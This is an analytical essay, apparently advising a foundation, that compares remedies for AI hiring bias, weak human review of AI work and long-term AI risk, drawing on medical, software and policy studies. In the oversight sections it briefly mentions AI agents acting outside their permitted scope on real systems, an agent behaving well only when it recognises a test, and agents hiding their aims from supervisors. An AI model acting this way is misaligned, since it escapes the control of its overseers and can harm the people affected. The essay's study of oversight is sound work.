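Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got most of these cases wrong. The danger is probably smaller in a real clinic, where AI is wrong much less often than 12 times in 40 and the radiologist's decision affects a patient. A separate experiment gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by about the same amount either way. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

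Sánchez also reports a trial that is directly relevant to the foundation's second proposal. It involved 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half of them received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. Even a course of that length did not prevent the harm, and we can't tell from the trial whether it reduced the harm, because every participant had taken it. Before paying for training, the foundation should ask the applicant to measure how many planted errors reviewers catch before and after the course.

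### More work than reviewers can read

Programmers have already had to review AI's work on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to the company's code that colleagues normally check before accepting.

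| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (earlier level = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them (earlier level = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. For every 100 pull requests the company produced in the earlier period, it later produced 310 in the same length of time. About 11 of the 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310. The number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold because the total and the share without review each roughly tripled.

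Quality did not clearly fall. Developers did not undo a larger share of the changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have read it carefully. The study covered a single company that gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so the increase in output may be unusually large.

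In hiring, an employer would be even less likely to notice that review had become inadequate. While bad code may crash, a wrongly rejected applicant just works somewhere else, so the employer doesn't see the mistake.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who no longer does the underlying work may also get worse at it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, cites a study of Polish doctors as an example. The rate at which the doctors found tumours without AI fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, not by 6% as Computer Weekly reports.

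The study covered 19 doctors at four clinics who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Each had done more than 2,000, according to The Hospitalist. Sánchez explains that the researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study did not assign patients at random, and the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods.

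A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
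|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the result includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Another difference between the studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had probably got used to waiting for a prompt rather than forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. That would be good news for a clinic whose system breaks down for a month, but it would help people who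 review AI much less, because they work with the system every day.

Neither study tested whether doctors catch the AI's mistakes, but a small experiment in Sánchez's review did. Ten British specialists read 60 breast examinations with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included an unusually large share of AI errors, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening.

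### The oversight paradox

*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article that gives its author's own views, generalizes these concerns. It argues that people keep the skill to judge a kind of work by doing it. As AI becomes more capable, they hand more of the work to it and get less practice. They also check less carefully because the system is usually right. A better system therefore leaves its reviewer less able to catch the errors it still makes. For example, a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

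The article also cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots had the information to catch a system's error but still erred about 55% of the time. The evidence that people trust automation too much is stronger than the evidence that they lose skill, which in medicine comes mainly from the Polish study.

People also have less motive to check software as it becomes more accurate. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a file properly and misses no errors. If the software gets one file in ten wrong, the reviewer finds an error about every 100 minutes. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, finding an error takes nearly 17 hours on average. An employer would be tempted to cut the reading time long before errors became that rare. Overruling the system also becomes riskier. Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows bad AI advice may be liable for a wrong diagnosis, and one who rejects good advice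 may be liable for ignoring it.

The article's comparison of AI and human test scores is less convincing. Experts answer about 65% of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly and the leading model about 94%, but a reviewer can often check work they could not have produced. For example, a doctor can look at the spot an AI has marked on a scan and decide whether it is an adenoma.

Checking is much harder when it means repeating the whole reasoning. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians apparently could not tell when to trust the model, though the trial did not test that explanation. The paradox is therefore most serious for judgements that cannot be checked quickly, such as whether a rejected applicant would have done the job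 well.

### Fewer errors, but fewer caught

An optimist can reply that oversight matters less as the system improves. The best evidence for this is a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial did not measure deaths, but it shows that people working with AI can do better than people alone, even if they spend less time reading scans.

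Whether an upgrade helps depends on two rates:

errors that get through = decisions × error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose hiring software judges 100,000 applicants a year and gets 10% of them wrong. Reviewers miss 20% of those errors. A new version gets only 6% wrong, but the reviewers trust it more and are out of practice, so they miss 60% of its errors.

old version: 100,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 2,000

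new version: 100,000 × 0.06 × 0.60 = 3,600

The error rate has fallen by 40%, but the share of errors that reviewers catch has halved, so 80% more errors get through. To keep the number that get through at 2,000, reviewers would have to catch two-thirds of the new version's errors.

By the same formula, the paradox would end if the new version got fewer than 2% of applicants wrong, because fewer errors would then get through than before even if nobody reviewed anything. The danger is greatest while a system is good enough for people to trust it but still makes many mistakes. Wider use extends that stage. If the software judged four times as many applicants, its error rate would have to fall below 0.5% before employers could drop review without increasing the total number of errors that get through. These percentages are invented, and none of the studies above measured both rates before and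 after an upgrade. An employer could measure them with planted errors.

The optimist can also propose that AI systems check each other. In the example, the reviewers miss 3,600 errors. If a second AI caught half of those, 1,800 would remain, fewer than with the old version. If it shared most of the first one's blind spots and caught only a tenth, 3,240 would remain. Two systems from the same supplier, or trained on similar data, may well share blind spots, as the hiring programs built on the same game results did. The software company's experience is mildly encouraging, since AI took over much of the reviewing and developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes. But that does not show which errors the AI reviewers missed.

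### AI that acts before anyone reviews it

A recruiter can still reverse a recommendation before the applicant receives a letter. An AI agent carries out a series of actions by itself, so a person may see the result only after it has affected someone, too late for a stop button to help. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that AI agents acted outside their permitted scope on real computer systems in 2026. The people in charge of those agents worked for the companies that built them, and presumably had more knowledge and authority than most recruiters.

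Oversight is already a problem because employers, hospitals and software companies rely on people who often cannot check AI's work properly. It is also part of the long-term risk in B2, because keeping control of much more capable AI depends on the same conditions. If task lengths keep doubling, reviewers will have to judge work that would have taken a person weeks but that the AI may finish in hours. Radiologists missed wrong suggestions even on a task they had trained for, and supervisors of a much more capable system might have to judge work that no person fully understands.

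Two differences make the long-term problem harder. The hiring program makes mistakes but does not hide them, while a more capable agent might learn to behave well only when it recognises a test. The bias audits showed that current models can already recognise some tests. Missed errors can also be harder to undo. An employer that discovers a wrongful rejection can invite the applicant back, but if an agent can do irreversible harm, its operators have to catch the first serious error.

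## Decide which problems need separate remedies and which can share them

The three proposals may partly overlap. If one piece of work reduced both bias and long-term risk, the foundation could pay for it without first deciding which matters more. How much such work exists depends on how each remedy operates. For example, a remedy that finds and corrects past mistakes does little against irreversible ones.

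### The case for separate remedies

Ordinary legal and statistical methods work well for hiring bias. An auditor with the right records can identify the applicants a program rejected and measure the gap between groups at each position. Discrimination law already gives those applicants a claim. An employer who loses in court can replace the program, pay compensation and invite people to apply again. These remedies can't undo a year out of work, but each correction can make the next year's decisions fairer.

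Long-term risk has none of these advantages. Its victims might include everyone alive and people not yet born. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, and no court could remedy a permanent loss of control. Governments and developers would have to prevent the harm even though they cannot agree on how likely it is or even how it would happen.

The two problems therefore need different standards of success. Suppose auditors find 90% of the positions where a program is biased, and employers fix them all. Most of the harm disappears, and the next audit can look for the rest. Now suppose AI agents make 20 attempts at something irreversible, and safeguards have a 90% chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all of them is:

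0.9^20 ≈ 12%

To raise that to 90%, the safeguards would have to stop about 99.5% of attempts. An organisation that aims to do well on average and improve each year will hire, budget and report differently from one that must avoid even a single failure.

Just Security's *Weighing the Risks*, written while governments were planning the first global AI summit, adds that different actors are best placed to handle different risks. It describes bias, privacy and the exploitation of workers as old problems that AI makes worse. It considers these mainly policy problems, which governments can address with existing regulations, standards and benchmarks. It argues that careful development and private research on safety and alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) would do the most to reduce the risk of losing control over powerful systems. Governments would fund research and regulate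 the models. The article also describes problems that nobody can plan for in detail until they appear. In its example, retraining truck drivers once seemed urgent, but artists turned out to have more to fear.

This division is a sensible starting point, but it is too neat. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from its models, but they still produced large gaps at some positions, so bias is partly an engineering problem. AI companies also have a commercial reason to cut safety research short when a rival is about to release a better model. If a government left the problem of control mainly to them, it would be relying on those with the most to gain from moving fast.

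Illinois law treats present bias and catastrophic risk separately. The state has rules for AI hiring tools, and NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen* reports that a further act will require large AI companies to set safety standards and be more transparent from January 2027. Because the rules are separate, a small supplier of hiring software does not have to write a plan for preventing catastrophes, and the state can act when a company fails to control its AI agents without having to treat the failure as employment discrimination.

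### The case for shared remedies

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) argues that the two factions can work together without settling their dispute, because some activities serve the goals of both. Baum thinks the more important division is between people who develop AI for its own sake and people who develop it to benefit society. He proposes that the factions work together on changing the norms of AI researchers, doing technical research that makes any AI more beneficial, and improving policy.

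The argument about norms depends on the norms lasting. If researchers learn to care about the social effects of today's AI, they should still care when much more capable systems arrive. Baum points out that norms against slavery, racism and sexism have lasted. That is encouraging, but those norms took generations to spread. Researchers who care about social effects also still have to find safeguards that work.

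Baum (2016) compares a military drone that kills civilians while hunting terrorists with a superintelligent system built to work on the stock market that physically attacks people. Both machines do harm as a side effect of pursuing another aim, so technical research on avoiding side effects could help with both. Hiring bias fits this pattern less well. The pymetrics programs learned to look for people who resembled an employer's current staff, and that aim may itself have caused the bias. If so, research on side effects would not help much.

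The policy argument is stronger because officials who learn how AI works in order to regulate hiring software will also understand more about the next generation of systems. Baum recommends fellowships and permanent government posts for AI specialists, though he concedes that private-sector salaries make recruitment hard. A legislature with a small committee staff could hire one such specialist and get better advice on both bias and long-term risk.

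In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) also call the division between the camps a mistake. They argue that people worried about the distant future should pay attention to present work because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People who work on present problems could in turn use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans. In the foundation's case, forecasters could warn the auditors if suppliers are likely to replace scoring programs with agents that interview candidates. The auditors could show the control researchers what employers do with a safeguard that gets in their way.

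People can also support the same policy for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. Such an agreement suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and the parties are unlikely to resolve their deeper disagreement soon. The countries that agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, did not have to agree on a philosophy of rights. In AI policy, two legislators could vote for the same bill to restrict surveillance, one because police already misuse it and the other because a future government could use it to make its rule permanent.

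Stix and Maas also use historical cases to argue that a united community has more influence. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on shared standards for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. These cases show that experts can shape policy on a new technology before its dangers are well understood, but three selected cases cannot show how often unity succeeds.

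Stix and Maas acknowledge that the approach has limits. An agreement can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. Suppose two board members of the foundation agree to fund outside evaluators for AI models, but one expects tests of how models treat job applicants and the other expects tests of whether models evade control. They will discover their disagreement when the evaluators have two weeks with a new model and time for only one set of tests. An early agreement can also end a discussion that would have produced a better policy for both sides. In the worst case, the parties agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything.

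Stix and Maas name four promising areas for agreement: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and people's freedom from hidden influence and surveillance. Bias in hiring is not on the list. They mention biased products only when they propose joint research on whether publicly naming a faulty product leads its maker to fix it. The two camps do share concerns, but many of these lie outside the problem that the foundation's first applicant wants to solve.

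In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue more broadly that serious harms of both kinds require oversight at every stage, from design and training to deployment and later adjustments. Their main example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same exercise can reveal toxic answers, dangerous knowledge and unexpected behaviour in new situations. They also propose that governments screen models before release and that companies be liable for the harm their products cause. Once a law exists, legislators can amend it to deal with new threats instead of starting again.

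Red teaming is a remedy both camps could use, but it would have missed most of what the pymetrics study found. The gaps appeared only when researchers counted recommendations at each position, and testing at the developer's offices would not have produced those counts. Tokson and colleagues accept that many uses of AI need their own rules as well. Their point about amendment is less reassuring than it seems, because legislators can also amend a law to delay or weaken it.

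### Present harms as a cause of larger risks

Another argument for shared remedies is that present harms make catastrophes more likely, so even someone who cared only about long-term risk would have a reason to reduce them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) develops this argument using the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of a risk factor. A risk factor is a situation that may not itself be an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond. The usual example is war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

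One of their routes requires no AI more capable than today's. It begins with the systems that choose what people see on social media, which promote emotional and divisive material because it holds users' attention. People become more polarised, less well informed and less trusting of public institutions. When a severe pandemic arrives, fewer of them follow quarantine rules or accept vaccines, so a disease that governments could have contained spreads much further.

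Other routes involve political power. Competition between states over AI could raise the risk of war and encourage developers to neglect safety. Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. Companies can also become strong enough to resist regulation. When Australia proposed in 2021 that online platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

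Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present all this as a hypothesis. They document many of the first steps, such as the spread of disinformation and surveillance, but they do not estimate how strongly each step affects the next. These strengths matter because they multiply. If only a tenth of an effect carries through each of three steps, a thousandth of it reaches the final risk:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

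Preventing a thousandth of an enormous harm could still be worthwhile, but the foundation would have to compare it with work that reduces the same risk directly. The paper also mostly leaves out how AI could make catastrophes less likely, for instance by helping scientists respond to a new disease, so it cannot show whether present AI raises or lowers existential risk overall. The paper suggests that tension between states matters most because it affects five of the six sources of risk considered, but describes such comparisons as highly uncertain.

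Bias in hiring or lending is not among the seven routes in their diagram. It might belong there if people who suffer discrimination lose trust in institutions and cooperate less in an emergency, but that claim would need its own evidence. For now, the risk-factor argument gives someone who believes in long-term risk a much better reason to fund work on disinformation or surveillance than to fund the hiring audit.

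### Seven remedies compared

The next table rates seven remedies for each problem. The ratings are judgements based on how each remedy works and the evidence about hiring and oversight. Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Limits on training include caps on computing power and agreed pauses.

| Remedy | Bias | Weak oversight | Long-term risk | Where a shared version fails |
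|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome audits | Strong | Strong, with planted errors | Weak | There are no past catastrophes to count |
| Incident reporting | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Rejected applicants rarely know that anything went wrong |
| Outside evaluators at AI companies | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | They do not see employers' job adverts or cut-off scores |
| Interpretability | Moderate | Moderate | Strong, if it works | A reason for one rejection does not reveal the gap between groups |
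| Liability | Strong | Moderate | Weak | No company could pay for a global catastrophe |
| Alignment research | Weak | Moderate | Strong | A model can faithfully carry out an employer's biased aim |
| Limits on training | None | Weak | Strong | Employers go on using the models they already have |

A shared incident-reporting system for bias and long-term AI risk would collect mostly security failures and very little about bias. Reporting works well when somebody notices the incident, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers. But a person turned down by a hiring program sees one rejection, which might have been correct, and has nothing to report. An official who used the system to compare the two problems would wrongly conclude that bias was rare.

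Liability has the opposite weakness. It can push suppliers of hiring software to look for bias, but it is a weak deterrent to very large harms because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's output. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the most the developer can expect to pay is 1% of its own value, or $10 billion, so it has a financial reason to prevent only a hundredth of the harm. Compulsory insurance would reduce the shortfall a little, but no insurer could cover a loss of that size.

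Alignment research does not automatically address bias, even though a biased model is not doing what people want. Training on human feedback, which developers use partly for alignment, mostly did not reduce the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found. People giving feedback may share the prejudice or never see examples that expose it. Alignment methods could help if developers aimed them at a particular bias, but someone would first have to find and measure it.

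Interpretability research is more likely to help with both problems. A method that reveals when a model is relying on an applicant's dialect might also reveal when an agent is hiding its aims. It is too early to count on this, and the foundation would still need outcome audits to find out how many people a fault affected.

Weak human oversight can share the most remedies with long-term risk, since an employer's reviewers and the supervisors of an advanced agent need the same conditions to catch a mistake. Researchers can study both groups by planting errors for them to find. The foundation could ask its second and third applicants to jointly design a study with one group of recruiters and one of programmers who supervise AI agents. The results would be less useful for systems that deliberately conceal their errors, so the research group would also have to test reviewers against AI trained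 to deceive them.

### One EU law with two timetables

The EU AI Act combines both approaches. It is a single law with a common set of institutions, but it sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending. In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus changed when some of these duties take effect.

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
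|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of duties on makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, therefore gained its full enforcement powers on schedule, as ComplexDiscovery noted when the amendment won final approval. The amendment added 16 months to the deadline for the duties that bear most directly on bias and oversight in hiring, including those in Article 14. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

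The official reasons are practical. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendment, explains that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance, so firms faced a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected. The amendment was also part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law. *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists ten simplification packages, on subjects from agriculture to defence. None of this suggests that the EU decided to put future risks above present ones.

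According to its text, the regulation does this without reducing protection for people's rights, but a duty gives no protection before it applies. In the earlier example, a screening program with a five-point gap judged 200,000 applicants from one group each year, and its use grew by 35% a year. If the duties would have closed the whole gap on the original date, a 16-month delay would deprive the group of about 16,400 places. That is an upper limit, because no law removes a gap immediately and people can still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

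The delay could still help applicants if it leads to better rules. Suppose that duties without proper standards would have closed half the gap in August 2026, and duties with good standards will close all of it in December 2027. By then, the group will have lost about 8,200 extra places because of the delay, but it will gain them back within about another 11 months. This argument fails if the EU could have applied the duties on time and added the standards later, because applicants would then have had half the benefit at once and the rest when the standards were ready. Supporters of the delay can reply that suppliers would have had to build their compliance systems twice. The dispute is therefore partly a factual one about how expensive it is to start with imperfect rules.

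Other parts of the amendment help with present harms. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it widens the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. Suppliers of high-risk systems already had limited permission to do this. Organisations that use those systems, and makers and users of other AI, may now do it too, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The permission takes effect before the delayed duties, so suppliers can start to prepare. It directly addresses one obstacle in the pymetrics study, where the race of most applicants was unknown. From December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Lawmakers could evidently act quickly on a present harm when the victims were obvious and the forbidden conduct was easy to describe.

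But the amendment also weakened a duty relevant to the foundation's second proposal. Firms used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff learn about it, and this change, unlike the delay, has no end date. The old duty already applied, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, that nothing already in force was rolled back.

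The timetable somewhat supports the case for separate remedies. A few companies make the leading general-purpose models, and one office supervises them. The high-risk duties fall on a very large number of suppliers and employers, and they need technical standards and authorities in 27 countries, so it is not surprising that the duties for general-purpose models were ready sooner. Enforcing those duties also does little to make up for the delay to the high-risk ones, because a developer's tests of a general model do not show how an employer in Lyon uses it to reject applicants. A single law can use the same officials, definitions and powers to obtain data for both problems, but it still needs separate duties for each, and either set can fall behind for its own reasons.

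### How fast growth strains each approach

Remedies get harder to keep separate as general-purpose models spread into specialised products. The same model might screen applicants for one firm and run experiments for another. If its developer retrains it to refuse suspicious instructions, the new version might also mark down applicants who write in an unfamiliar dialect. The safety regulator would see an improvement, while the employment regulator may not know about the change. Separate agencies would at least need to tell each other when a widely used model changes.

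Fast growth also weakens the assumption that bias can wait to be corrected. The University of Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, in *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, argues that correcting problems later becomes less feasible as AI grows more sophisticated and enters more important areas of life. It describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time they see them, the technology is hard to change. It recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, where effects are near enough to study but not yet entrenched. At the recent pace METR measured, however, the time horizon would double 15 times in five years, increasing about 33,000-fold. Even if growth slows well before then, plans that depend on what AI can do in five years will need frequent revision.

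Fast growth in AI capability also weakens shared remedies, but in a different way. Norms take time to spread, and Baum's argument works only if they spread before the more capable systems arrive. Agreements of the kind Stix and Maas describe may not last as long, because each new capability can expose a disagreement that the parties had set aside. Lawmakers can try to avoid this with general wording. Baum cites a suggestion that a law could require developers to choose the design that is more beneficial to society. Such a law would never go out of date, but a court could not easily tell whether anyone had broken it.

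Rules on bias can be both precise and durable if they regulate the result instead of the technology. A selection rate means the same thing whether a simple formula or an advanced agent chose the applicants. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is nearly as durable, as long as someone keeps the errors realistic. Long-term risk has no such measure, because by the time the result is visible it may be too late. Rules for it have to rely on signs of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and those tests can become too easy within months. During the EU's 16-month delay, task lengths would grow 16-fold at METR's recent pace and about fivefold at its older one. The foundation can therefore write its audit grant around the gap at each position and keep that definition for three years, but the research grant needs money set aside to replace its tests.

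## Check whether concern about one problem crowds out the other

The foundation could agree that the hiring audit and the control research both deserve money and still find that funding one leaves less for the other. The distraction hypothesis is the broader claim that attention to long-term risk reduces attention to near-term problems. If it is true, a grant for control research also makes other funders and legislators a little less likely to act on bias.

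### The hypothesis since 2016

Kate Crawford made an early version of this argument in the New York Times in 2016, in *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, where she called concern about long-term AI risk a distraction. She observed that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, while developers were building sexism and racism into systems already in use. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) recounts the motive she suggested, that a superintelligent "apex predator" might be the biggest risk for the affluent white men who dominate the debate, while people who already face bias are under threat now. The Undark article replies that such arguments, even if valid, do not answer Bostrom's main concern.

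Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, explain more fully how the distraction could happen. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose priorities. People also copy each other's choice of what to worry about, so attention gathers on a few subjects. Rules written for superintelligence, such as limits on publishing AI models, might even make it harder to require transparency or prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues do not want to stop research on long-term risk, but they object to making that risk a global priority.

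A more recent version comes from AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how algorithms affect society. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that the group takes long-term risks seriously. Their main objection is to a way of calculating. Suppose a grant reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, and a trillion people could live in the future:

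1,000,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 1,000 lives

No hiring audit could match that, although nobody can measure a change of one in a billion. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that this method is designed to override present concerns, and that real dialogue is impossible while it dominates. They are right about a funder who applies the calculation without limit. But a funder can care about future people while giving little weight to numbers nobody can check, or set aside a fixed sum for each problem.

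They also describe the influence of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of money and access to policymakers, but it does not show that work on bias lost anything.

These writers treat attention as a single supply, but long-term concern could crowd out public worry, research money and staff, legislative time, or the remit of official bodies. People can become more worried about two things at once, and research budgets can grow, but a legislative session has a fixed number of days. A minister can rewrite an agency's remit without any change in public opinion. Evidence about one of these therefore does not settle whether long-term concern crowds out the others.

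### Public worry

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines that presented AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. Another group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

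Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, mainly on whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings, in points on the scale. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

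| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
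| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of causing immediate harm. Only one result fits the distraction hypothesis, a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of about −0.18 to +0.40 points, so the headlines could have slightly reduced the perceived impact of immediate harms in that study, but probably not by as much as 0.42. People in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them.

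This is good evidence about opinion, but people rating risks don't have to choose between them. A participant can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, while a foundation has to divide a limited budget. The first two studies also asked people to rank the risks, which does require a choice, but the published test of the hypothesis uses the ratings. Reading five headlines in a survey is also very different from following the news for years.

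The paper's title is therefore too broad. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the result is evidence against a simple effect on individuals but does not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

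### The argument in two premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument that critics make in the media.

Discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation. It also leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks and politicians to focus their bills on future AI.

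D2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today.

D3. Therefore it distracts from the harm AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect in D1, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether discussion of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

The objections about causes are convincing. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation because it could have increased both investment and fear. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they have also dominated policy debates in many other industries, including tobacco and energy, where companies usually played risks down.

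Their evidence about companies and politicians is weaker. They point out that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that the company took the feature offline. This shows that a company will react to a present harm that publicly embarrasses it, but people wrongly rejected by hiring software rarely attract that kind of publicity.

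Swoboda and colleagues also cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk and signed several on current problems such as deepfakes. Newsom evidently was not distracted, but legislators had already spent time on the bill he vetoed. To find out whether the bill displaced other work, someone would have to compare committee hours and the bills that never got a hearing. Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as larger dangers in a single document. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

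Other evidence about legislative time is no clearer. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called fears about human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. This warning shows that legislators know about the crowding-out hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is true. The EU's delay to its rules for high-risk AI doesn't confirm it either, since lawmakers gave practical reasons for the delay.

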